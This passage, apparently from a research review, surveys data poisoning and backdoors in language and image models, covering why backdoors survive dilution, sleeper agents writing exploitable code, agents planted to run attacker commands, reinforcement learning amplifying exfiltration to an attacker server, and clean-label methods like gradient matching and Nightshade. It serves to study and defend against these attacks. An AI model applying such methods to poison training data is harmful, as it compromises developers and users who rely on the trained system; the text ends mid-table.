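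A reader proposed an explanation in the comments on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post by the same researchers. Clean data hardly ever contains a rare trigger, so training on it does little to remove the trigger's effect, whereas a general preference affects ordinary answers, so every clean answer helps train the model out of it. This is still a hypothesis, but simple arithmetic shows how it could work.

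Suppose there are *n* clean examples and *m* poisoned ones, and the attacker wants to move some number in the model from 0 to 1. If the number stands for a general opinion, all the examples bear on it. The least-squares fit is their average, m/(n + m), which is the poison rate. If the number comes into play only when a trigger is present, the clean examples place no constraint on it, like the coefficient of *t* in the earlier line-fitting example. Suppose the only resistance is a fixed penalty λ on moving away from 0. Minimising m(1 − c)² + λc² then gives

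c = m/(m + λ)

and *n* has dropped out. With λ = 50, 250 poisoned examples move *c* to 0.83 whether there are ten thousand clean examples or ten million. The same 250 move the general opinion to 0.024 in the first case and 0.000025 in the second.

Real training is more complicated, because a network has to learn to recognise the trigger, and each adjustment on clean text may undo a little of what it learned. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a somewhat more realistic case exactly, using a single artificial neuron. They calculated how strong a trigger must be, measured by how far it shifts an input, for a backdoor to work at a given poison rate *e*. In a purely linear model, the required strength grows as e^(−1/2). If the neuron can also learn a feature that detects the trigger, it grows only as e^(−1/4). Diluting the poison 20-fold then requires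 a trigger about 2.1 times as strong, compared with 4.5 times in the linear model. In this theory, clean data still weakens a backdoor, but slowly. The calculation assumes unlimited data and treats poison only as a share of it, so it makes a near-constant number of poisoned examples more plausible but does not derive one.

The runs by Pallakonda and colleagues best support the push-back hypothesis because they show both patterns. Whether the model responded to the trigger depended on the number of poisoned examples, but whether it also misbehaved without the trigger depended on the balance between poisoned and clean ones. Among models with a working backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on no more poisoned than clean examples misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned than clean examples. Clean examples seem to have suppressed misbehaviour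 without the trigger but done little to prevent it when the trigger was present.

Another result from Draganov and colleagues fits less clearly. They sorted prompts by how open-ended they were and found that poisoned answers to prompts like "tell me a story" worked much better than poisoned answers to factual questions. Yet a mixture of poisoned open-ended and poisoned factual answers worked better than one in which the second half was clean. Perhaps the poisoned factual answers have a weak effect, or perhaps, as another reader suggested, they just don't counteract the poison as clean answers do.

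The two main experiments also differ in ways other than the trigger. One mostly concerns pretraining with blatant poison at very low rates, the other fine-tuning with subtle poison at rates of tens of per cent. The result on the share of poisoned data comes from one model and one target. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so their results can't show what happens without a trigger. A direct test would teach a single behaviour with and without a trigger, and vary the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. *Layer of Truth* (2025) sets out part of such a design, with further pretraining on true and false versions of the same facts and a false share of 10% to 100%. Varying the total number of statements as well would separate the effect of the share of false statements from the effect of their number.

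### Medical misinformation

False medical claims in training data can do harm without a trigger. In a 2025 Nature Medicine study, Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a US health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, whose team did the work, told NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that the concern was language models' heavy reliance on unverified text.

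*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, describes an experiment with a poison rate of 0.001%. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so a developer relying on them would have noticed nothing. The researchers also built a check that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful.

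A rise of 4.8% is small compared with a backdoor that works almost every time, but it is surprisingly large for a poison rate of one in 100,000 if clean data counteracts the poison. The effect may depend on the poison's share of the text on the same subject. If a topic made up 0.01% of a dataset, poison equal to 0.001% of the whole would be about 9% of the training text on that topic. Obscure subjects would then be much easier to poison than popular ones.

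The result doesn't settle whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data, and the difference is large at current scales. If an attacker needs to control 0.001% of the tokens, poisoning Olmo 3's pretraining data, which has 5.9 trillion tokens, would take 59 million poisoned tokens. That is about 140 times as many as 250 of the gibberish documents contain.

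### General loss of quality

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this in models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They inserted invented chat exchanges into web text, each with a trigger followed by random characters or by French, and then tested the models on clean text only. For each poisoned model they trained a clean twin with the same design, number of tokens and schedule, and calculated

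Δ = (poisoned model's perplexity ÷ clean twin's perplexity) − 1

A Δ of 0.05 means that perplexity on clean text is 5% higher. The damage roughly followed a power law in the poison rate *e*, Δ ≈ C × e^a. The exponent *a* wasn't a whole number, and it drifted during training. At the end of the planned training, both *C* and *a* were larger in larger models.

A fractional exponent is odd, because a smooth model should give exactly 2. Take a model with one adjustable number *w*, and let the clean loss (the error that training reduces) be ½h(w − w₀)², a bowl with its lowest point at w₀. At that point the poison's loss has some slope *g*. Training on the mixture (1 − e)P + eQ settles where the two pulls balance, which for small *e* is

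w − w₀ ≈ −eg/h

This shift increases the clean loss by e²g²/(2h). The shift is proportional to the poison rate, but the clean loss is nearly flat near its minimum, so small shifts increase it very little. The same is true of the thermometers from the first section. Two false readings in a hundred move the mean by 10 degrees, a squared error of 100, while one moves it by 5 degrees, a squared error of 25.

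Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of weights, provided that the losses are mathematically smooth and the bowl curves upwards in every direction. There can be further terms, but only in e³ and higher whole-number powers of e. Seddik and Seddik found the same square law for clean accuracy in their backdoored neuron, which helps explain why tests on clean data are so poor at revealing small amounts of poison.

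Some departure from the square has ordinary causes. Developers stop training before a model reaches minimum loss, and away from the minimum the damage is proportional to *e*. A poisoned model trained on the same total number of tokens as its clean twin also gets slightly fewer clean tokens, which should add damage roughly proportional to *e*. A sum of *e* and *e²* terms can look like a fractional power over a limited range of poison rates. Halder and colleagues argue that the linear term from early stopping doesn't account for the exponents in their larger models.

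They trace the fraction to rare, extreme data. Suppose that genuine thermometer readings are occasionally enormous, and that the chance of one above *u* falls off as u^(−q). Nobody can now throw out the high readings without losing real information. Capping every reading at some level τ lowers the genuine average by about τ^(−(q−1)) and lets the false readings move it by about eτ. A low cap loses too much of the truth, and a high one lets in too much poison. The two errors are equal when τ is about e^(−1/q). The total error is then about e^(1−1/q), and squaring it gives damage of

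e^(2−2/q)

The exponent is fractional because the best cap changes as the poison gets rarer. When *q* is large, extreme readings are very unlikely and the exponent returns to 2.

This assumes plenty of clean data about everything. Halder and colleagues also solved a case in which each feature of the data has only a few clean examples, so that a single poisoned one can overwhelm them. A lower poison rate then means fewer spoiled features, but those it does reach are spoiled just as badly. The exponent becomes q/(q + 2). For q = 2, the consequences of cutting the poison rate to a hundredth are very different:

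| Case | Exponent | Damage left |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth model | 2 | 1/10,000 |
| Extreme data, many clean examples per feature | 1 | 1/100 |
| Extreme data, few clean examples per feature | 1/2 | 1/10 |

Simulations of the simplified model agreed with both fractional formulas. Extending the result to language models is more speculative, with the length of training replacing the cap. A model quickly learns whatever strongly affects its loss and slowly learns the rest, so longer training lets it learn more of the faint clean signal but also gives the poison more time to take effect. This would produce a fractional exponent only if the model's loss were almost flat in a great many directions, and the researchers found signs of this in one model with 168 million parameters. They also warn that the law may fail at very low poison rates. Their experiments used higher rates than backdoor studies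 do, so the curve is a poor guide to how much general damage 250 documents would cause.

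## What survives later training on clean data

Fine-tuning reliably corrects only the behaviour that its examples touch, so it may leave the effects of poisoning in place. Developers still have some reason to hope that later training will remove them. Fine-tuning changes behaviour a great deal, turning a program that continues web pages into one that answers questions, and its datasets are small enough for people to check. Neural networks also tend to lose abilities that training no longer exercises.

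The earlier line-fitting example shows why a backdoor can survive later training on clean data. The poisoned model predicts y = a + bx + ct, with c at −105, so it goes wrong only when t = 1. Suppose the developer trains it further on clean points that follow y = 2x, all with t = 0. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. So b moves to 2 and the model fits the new data, but the backdoor remains because c, whose input is always 0, stays at −105.

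A neural network's weights aren't separated so neatly, and a step on clean data usually disturbs a backdoor at least a little. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with a first-order approximation. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor works well, and let g_b and g_c be the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean loss (the directions in which each rises fastest). After one clean step with learning rate η, the backdoor's loss is about

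L − η(g_b · g_c)

If the gradients of the backdoor and the clean data point in unrelated directions, their dot product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the gradients conflict and strengthens it if they agree. In the team's experiments, backdoors survived fine-tuning better when they started out stronger and when their gradients agreed more with those of the clean data.

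Souly and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data, some of it related to the planted behaviour and some not. They trained a Llama model, backdoored to comply with harmful requests, on unrelated harmless instructions. Its attack success rate fell to nearly zero, but only after about 100,000 examples. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, backdoored to switch to German, on German questions answered in English, and 100 examples cut the success rate to below 30%. The models and behaviours differ, so the thousandfold gap in the number of examples is only a rough comparison.

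Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia. Backdoors planted with different mixtures of data all worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different speeds, and one that weakened faster than another early on was later the more effective of the two. A test right after planting is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

### Which planted behaviours lasted

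Much of the concern about persistence comes from the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes made the models better at telling the real trigger from near misses. But Hubinger's team planted the behaviour by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and an attacker who can only put text on the web can't do that.

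Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested a case closer to the outsider's position. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots through fine-tuning and preference training on clean data, and compared them with unpoisoned models put through the same steps.

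| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after both clean stages |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt, including private parts | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |

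The gibberish backdoor lasted even at a poison rate of 0.001%. (The experiments with 250 documents stopped at the end of pretraining, so they don't show whether so few are enough for this.)

The failure of the last attack is consistent with the idea that clean examples correct the behaviors they cover. The fine-tuning and preference data contained many harmful requests paired with safe answers, but ordinary conversations don't train a model to avoid writing gibberish after a strange string. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the poisoned models may have been too weak to learn coherent harmful answers, since they often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text when the trigger was present. The models received only 5% of the training their design was intended for.

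### Brand preferences that shrink in larger models

Graf and colleagues also trained models to test the effect of planted comments in the training data. They chose three pairs of competitors (two carmakers, two aircraft makers and two vaccine makers) and wrote 60 short questions for each pair, with answers favouring one side. For each pair, they put 40 questions and answers into the pretraining data, without a trigger, and kept 20 for testing. They then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety data from the Olmo 3 project.

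The test compared the likelihoods a model assigned to two answers to the same question, identical except that the brand names were swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the scores of poisoned and clean models of the same size, when 0.1% of pretraining tokens were poisoned. The last column is calculated from the other two.

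| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally well in pretraining, but the larger ones kept much less of it. The remaining shifts in the two largest models are small and may be mostly noise, since the clean models' scores ranged from 51% to 57% after fine-tuning.

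Using more poison only slightly increased the shift that remained after fine-tuning. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a poison rate of 0.001% produced a shift of 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 after it. A hundred times as much poison produced a shift of 19.0 points before and 2.6 after.

The format of the poison also affected whether it lasted. Most of these results come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Plain text without speaker labels, which looks more like a real comment, worked equally well in pretraining, but after fine-tuning its effect on the largest model was −0.3 points, effectively zero.

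These experiments also used a lot of poison for someone who would have to post it in comments. The largest model read about 52 billion tokens, so even a rate of 0.001% means 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length assumed in the team's posting estimates. At the survival rates given earlier, getting that many into the data would take about 250,000 posts. That looks like a lot of work to shift a small chatbot built this way by two points.

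### Agents that run an attacker's command

The results are much more worrying in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where Hu, Hu and colleagues planted an action instead of an opinion. When the trigger appeared, the model was meant to run a command chosen by the attacker. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, again with 0.1% poisoned. Clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

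The triggers were either rare strings or ordinary ones. A rare string doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. An ordinary string looks harmless and can turn up in a user's own request without the attacker doing anything. The table shows the attack success rate after all the clean stages, averaged over three training runs. An attack "within 32 tries" counts as successful if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

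| Parameters | Ordinary string, within 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, within 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Success within 32 tries is a reasonable measure if many people use the agent and the attacker needs to succeed only once. For a single user, the lower figures are more informative. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, 32 tries would succeed on 44% of prompts, but they succeeded on only 10.5%. Some of the gap comes from averaging over runs of different strength, but the backdoor must also work fairly often on certain prompts and almost never on others.

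Chance played a large part. The three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ended at anything from 24% to 84% with the ordinary string.

Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor more effective. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its average success rate within 32 tries rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after fine-tuning, probably because the model first had to learn the format in which agents receive requests and give commands. The rate was then 91% after preference training and 93% after reinforcement learning.

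The backdoor was not apparent in normal use. On a standard set of command-line requests, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command. On the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Agents trained without poison never produced it. After pretraining, the poisoned models' benchmark scores were within a point of the unpoisoned models' at every size.

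The design of the poisoned documents mattered a great deal. Some were sample dialogues in which the trigger appeared and an assistant responded with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, like documentation. With the ordinary string in the largest model, prose reached the 92.7% in the table and dialogues only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that dialogues teach a pattern of response, which later conversations overwrite, while prose teaches something like a fact, which remains because nothing in the clean data corrects it. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the results well. Prose is also harder to spot than a fake conversation, which makes filtering more difficult.

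All this took far more than 250 documents. In one run at each of the three sizes, 250 documents that stated the rule for the ordinary string produced no successful attacks after the stages of training on clean data.

### Why the effect of model size differs

After later training on clean data, larger models lost more of a planted brand preference but kept more of a planted command. The two teams' measures of success exaggerate this contrast. The command test gave agents 32 tries, which makes a weak backdoor look stronger, while the brand test measured which of two answers was more likely on average. But the agents' success rate on a single try also rose with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%, so the number of tries can't explain why larger models kept more of the command.

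The amount of poison can't explain it either. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text, so at a fixed poisoning rate the largest model trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet it retained less after clean training. The agents trained on the same amount of poison at every size.

Every planted brand preference was written as a sample answer, even in the unlabelled version. Sample dialogues also worked badly in the agents, so the format could be one reason so little of the preference was left. The format doesn't explain the trend, because the dialogues' success rate with the ordinary string also rose with model size, from 0.0% to 3.2%.

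That leaves the trigger and the difference between a rule and an opinion. If clean answers counteract a general preference but not a backdoor, as suggested earlier, both effects could be stronger in a larger model. It may be better at applying a lesson such as "compare products fairly" to brands the examples never mention, which would weaken the planted opinion, while its better memory for rare facts would help preserve the backdoor rule. Both trends could then come from larger models learning more from their training data. This is a guess, and Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence against it. They planted preferences of the same kind in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the preferences lasted through fine-tuning and preference training with no clear relation to size.

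The two studies also barely overlap in model size. The brand experiments stopped at 1.3 billion parameters, and most of the loss had happened by 709 million, close to where the agent experiments began. Extending either trend to models hundreds of times larger would be rash.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Preference training can suppress a backdoor if it covers the planted behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data (2%) made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then cut the success rate to nearly zero, whether the model learned directly from pairs of answers or from a separate model trained to score answers.

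The preference pairs came from a public collection about harmlessness. The agents' preference training used safety pairs from the same collection, which left the backdoor at about 91%. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect if the examples correct only the behavior they cover, since the pairs are about refusing harmful requests, not about which commands to type.

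Sanderson and colleagues say that preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. They cite runs in which small amounts of poison in both stages worked, though neither amount was enough alone. But in those runs the second dose was added during preference training, before any clean preference training could have removed the first. The result shows that checking each dataset separately can underestimate an attack, but not that a trace of the backdoor remains after clean training.

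Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. If the trigger never appears, the model never gets a low reward for responding to it. Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor in coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters through clean fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The attacker in their scenario supplied the model itself, so the backdoor's success rate started at 100%. Fine-tuning cut it to 8%, 20% and 7%, and reinforcement learning left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. With 100 test cases per model, the one-point changes are too small to be meaningful. When the team adjusted the 7-billion-parameter model beforehand to make its backdoor more durable, the success rate was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

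*Kerkoporta* (2026) also reports that a backdoor survived clean training, in this case a short phase of reinforcement learning on a coding agent with 4 billion parameters. Planting the backdoor had hurt the agent's ordinary performance. The clean training repaired that damage, while attack success went from 94.8% to 96.2%. A developer who judged the training by the agent's test results would have considered it a success.

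Reinforcement learning can strengthen a planted behaviour that earns reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach two models to send questions to a server controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models did so at most 0.2% of the time. But the server gave correct answers, so the rare attempts that used it scored better than those that didn't, and reinforcement learning on clean data made them more frequent. The rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of prompts used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones.

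This attack requires training tasks that resemble the poisoned examples and an environment that lets the model reach the internet. The initial poisoning must also be strong enough. When Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure on a model whose fine-tuning data was only 2% poisoned, reinforcement learning did not amplify the behaviour.

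## Poisoned examples built to look ordinary

Much of the poison described so far, such as a run of random tokens or a photograph of a cat captioned as a dog, would be easy to recognise if anyone looked at it. Software can catch wrong captions too. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, mixed wrongly captioned pictures into web data and scored every pair with a model that measures how well a caption fits its picture. Filtering by these scores caught 89% of the poisoned pairs but also rejected 10% of the clean ones.

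Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem because every example has the right label. The attacker changes a few training images so slightly that a person would still label them the same way. A model trained on them then misclassifies a different image, which the attacker chose beforehand and doesn't need to alter. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular suitcase as safe. Someone could check every training image by hand and find nothing wrong, and the scanner would work normally on other luggage.

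### Feature collision

An image classifier turns the pixels of a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer separates the classes by drawing a boundary between their features. Two pictures can look quite different to a person and still have nearly the same features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to make a poisoned image out of two others. One is the target *t*, say a photograph of a fish that the model should mistake for a dog. The other is a base image *b*, an ordinary photograph of a dog. The poisoned image is the *x* that minimises

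‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) stands for the features of *x*. The first term pulls the features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps the pixels close to those of the dog. The number β sets the balance between them. The result looks like a dog, so an honest person labels it "dog".

Suppose there are only two features, *u* and *v*. The dogs in the training data all lie at u = −2 and the fish at u = 2, with *v* between −1 and 1, so the line u = 0 separates them. The target is an unusual fish at (1, 3), on the fish side of the line. The attacker adds a poisoned dog whose features are also (1, 3). To classify this dog correctly, training has to move the boundary, for example by tilting it to u = v/2. The ordinary dogs and fish are still classified correctly, but the target is now on the dogs' side. When the collision is exact, as it is here, no boundary can separate the target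 from the poisoned dog.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a pretrained network. They kept its features fixed and trained only the last layer, on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poisoned image. They repeated the experiment 1,099 times with different targets, and the attack worked every time. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The set-up partly explains the perfect success rate, because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images and could fit all of them, including the poisoned one.

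The attack is much harder when the victim retrains the whole network. In a test with frogs and aeroplanes, retraining changed the earlier layers so that the poisoned frog's features moved back among those of the other frogs, while the target's stayed among those of the aeroplanes. To counter this, the team used 50 poisoned images made from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This raised the success rate to about 60% when the aim was to have a bird classified as a dog. The network was small and started from pretrained weights, so the test did not show whether the attack works when a network is trained from scratch.

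An attacker also has to know the features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the victim's network, but two networks can give the same picture very different features. One response is to surround the target with several poisoned images, which *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) illustrates with poisoned frogs around an aeroplane. In the example above, the target is exactly halfway between poisoned dogs at (0, 3) and (2, 3). Any straight boundary that puts both poisoned dogs on the dogs' side also puts the target there, so no single image has to match the target.

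### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues took a different approach that doesn't rely on fixed features. The simplest way to make a model misread the target would be to put the target itself in the training data with the wrong label. A checker might notice that, so the attacker looks for correctly labelled images that push the weights in the same direction. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and g_p the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images with their own correct labels. The attacker adjusts the poisoned images to minimise

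1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

This is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, usually 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

A model with two weights shows why several images help. Suppose the target's gradient g_t is (0, 2) and two poisoned images have gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Neither matches g_t well alone, but they add up to (0, 2), so the objective is 0. A training step on both with learning rate η lowers the loss on the wrongly labelled target by about 4η, although the target isn't in the data. Zhan and colleagues used the same first-order approximation to study whether clean training weakens a backdoor, but here the attacker arranges for the gradients to agree.

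The attacker calculates the match for one trained model and hopes it holds for the different weights the victim's model will have during training. It held well enough in the network the team tracked. Training on clean data mostly pushed the model away from the planted error, but with the poison added, training pushed it toward the error throughout.

Gradient matching worked far better than feature collision when the victim trained from scratch. With 1% of a small image dataset poisoned, it succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, while feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time. Poisoning 0.05% of ImageNet's more than one million training images, or about 600 pictures, gave an 80% success rate. Making the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, and the team estimated that the best earlier method would have needed more than 500 days.

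Developers often crop, shift and flip pictures at random during training, which can weaken the attack. In one comparison, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose to 91% when the attacker included the same random changes in computing the poisoned pictures.

### How far the image results carry over

Not knowing the victim's network is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. On a standard set of 100 test cases, poison made with ResNet-18 worked 45% of the time on ResNet-18 and 36% on MobileNet-V2, which has a related design, but only 8% on the older VGG11. Poison made with all three networks together worked in 35% to 49% of cases, but this requires the attacker to have a good idea of which networks the victim might use. Against a Google service whose internal design the researchers didn't know, the planted error was the model's top prediction in one run out of five.

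The networks in these tests date from 2018 or earlier, and all those with a known design process images through small filters that slide across the picture. Many current models use transformers, a design the tests didn't cover. ImageNet is also far smaller than LAION-2B-en, which lists more than 2 billion images. The exact success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a large image model today. Later researchers have built on both methods, however, applying gradient matching to language models and a form of feature collision to image generators.

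### Text that never contains the trigger

Text is harder to disguise than an image, because any changed word is visible, while an attacker can shift a pixel by an amount nobody sees. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead hid the connection between the poison and its effect. They planted backdoors triggered by ordinary phrases, such as a film title, using poisoned examples that contained none of the phrase's words. A developer who noticed that the model misjudged the film and searched the training data for its title would find no poison. The attacker also doesn't need to supply the trigger, because ordinary users write about films.

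To find such examples, the team simulated a single training step. If θ stands for the current weights, L_train for the loss on the training data with the poison included and η for the learning rate, the weights after the step are

θ′ = θ − η∇L_train(θ)

The attacker wants a poisoned example that minimizes the model's loss on the intended errors at θ′. The search started with sentences containing the trigger phrase and replaced one token at a time, keeping this loss low, until no token of the phrase was left.

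The team tested the attack on three tasks. The first model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Adding 50 poisoned examples to about 67,000 clean ones made it label 49% of negative sentences containing the film title as positive, while its ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. The same number of examples that openly used the title worked 100% of the time, so concealment roughly halved the effect. The second was a language model whose training data included 150 concealed examples, and it wrote negative text about a brand of phone in nearly 20% of samples. The third model translated from German, and up to 150 poisoned examples, some of them repeats, made it translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" over 40% of the time. For the translation task, the team had to let the poisoned examples include the word "coffee".

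The poisoned sentences were often ungrammatical, but they were still hard to find because real reviews contain plenty of odd writing too. When the team ranked the training sentences by perplexity and checked the 622 with the highest perplexity, about 9% of those it ranked, it found only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones.

### Proving that a model trained on a dataset

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training text. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset check whether someone had trained a model on it.

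The owner draws a secret prompt and response at random from the model's vocabulary, so both are meaningless. The owner then looks for texts whose gradient points in the same direction as the secret's gradient, much as Geiping and colleagues did with images. Tokens can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the search adjusts a blend of possible tokens at each position, then draws actual tokens from the blends. The owner scatters the resulting texts through the dataset before releasing it.

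The slant in *Phantom Transfer* also came from texts that never referred to its subject, but these were answers that a model wrote in ordinary language, rather than text calculated token by token.

To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the 20 that the model rates most likely at that position. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so if the model never saw the dataset, a randomly chosen token has about a 0.04% chance of matching (20 in 49,136). The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution. With four secrets of five tokens each, the owner checks 20 tokens and should expect 0.008 matches by chance. Three matches would happen by chance about once in 13 million tests.

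The team trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't change noticeably. For the largest model, the probability of getting such a good match by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The best competing test reached about 10⁻¹⁵, and it needed the model's full list of probabilities, which companies rarely provide. Putting the secret itself into the data worked even better, but a developer can stop a model from repeating its training text word for word, which would hide the evidence.

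A number like 10⁻⁵⁵ rules out coincidence and shows that the poisoned texts reached the model, but they may have come from somebody else's copy of the dataset. To use the method, the owner must know how the suspect model divides text into tokens and must first train a similar model. The poison also can't protect a dataset that is already public. The main weakness is that the poisoned texts are gibberish, and a public quality filter classified every one as low quality. The texts were also repeated in the data, so removing exact copies would weaken them further. A pipeline like Olmo 3's would probably remove the dataset's mark before training began.

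### Nightshade

Artists have used similar techniques to defend their pictures. The best-known tools are Glaze and Nightshade, both from the University of Chicago. Glaze is meant to stop people from teaching a model an artist's style with a few of the artist's pictures. Nightshade attacks the general model and is intended to make training on scraped pictures costly.

Shan and colleagues noticed that even huge datasets contain relatively few pictures of any one thing. In a LAION dataset of 600 million images, about 0.1% of captions mention dogs, and more than 92% of the nouns they counted are each linked to fewer than 240,000 images. An attacker who wants to corrupt one concept therefore has to counteract only the clean pictures of that concept and closely related ones.

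Nightshade can make a model draw cats when someone asks for dogs. It takes a real photograph of a dog with its real caption and changes the photograph slightly, so that its features come close to those of a generated picture of a cat. This is feature collision again, with a penalty if the change becomes too visible, but the owner's goal is to affect every request for a dog rather than one chosen picture.

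With 50 such images per concept, the attack worked 70% to 80% of the time on four image generators, and with 200 it worked more than 84% of the time. When the team made the poisoned images with a different model than the one they attacked, it still worked at least 72% of the time. After a model that had learned from 500 poisoned images was trained further on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still worked 84% of the time.

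These numbers are small, but for three of the generators the team was updating an existing model with just 100,000 new images. At the usual rate, about 100 of those would have captions that mention dogs, so 100 poisoned dog images would match them in number. For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion to the number of clean images of related concepts, and averaged 2% of it. This fits the earlier suggestion about medical misinformation, that the poison's share of the material on the same subject matters when there is no rare trigger. A company that trains on billions of images from scratch would be much harder to affect than one that makes a small update.

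### Unlearnable examples

Another approach makes data useless for training without planting any particular error. An unlearnable example contains a small change that makes it too easy to learn from. The owner searches for changes δ that minimise the training loss together with the weights θ:

min over θ, min over δ, of the average loss on (x + δ, y)

Here *x* is the original input and *y* its label. If every photograph of a cat has the same faint pattern and every photograph of a dog has another, a model can reach a very low loss by learning the two patterns. Training then does little to make it learn what cats and dogs look like, and it does badly on new photographs because they lack the patterns.

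Researchers introduced the idea for images in 2021. Later versions for text relied on words associated with a particular label, which works for classifying reviews but not for open-ended answers. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) designed a version for language models. They trained one model to rewrite questions and left the answers unchanged. They then briefly fine-tuned a second model on each rewritten batch and measured how much worse it became on clean questions. The rewriting model received a higher reward the more the second model's performance fell, and a penalty if the text became less natural or lost its meaning.

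The table shows scores in per cent for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on clean or protected data.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After clean data | After protected data |
|---|---|---|---|
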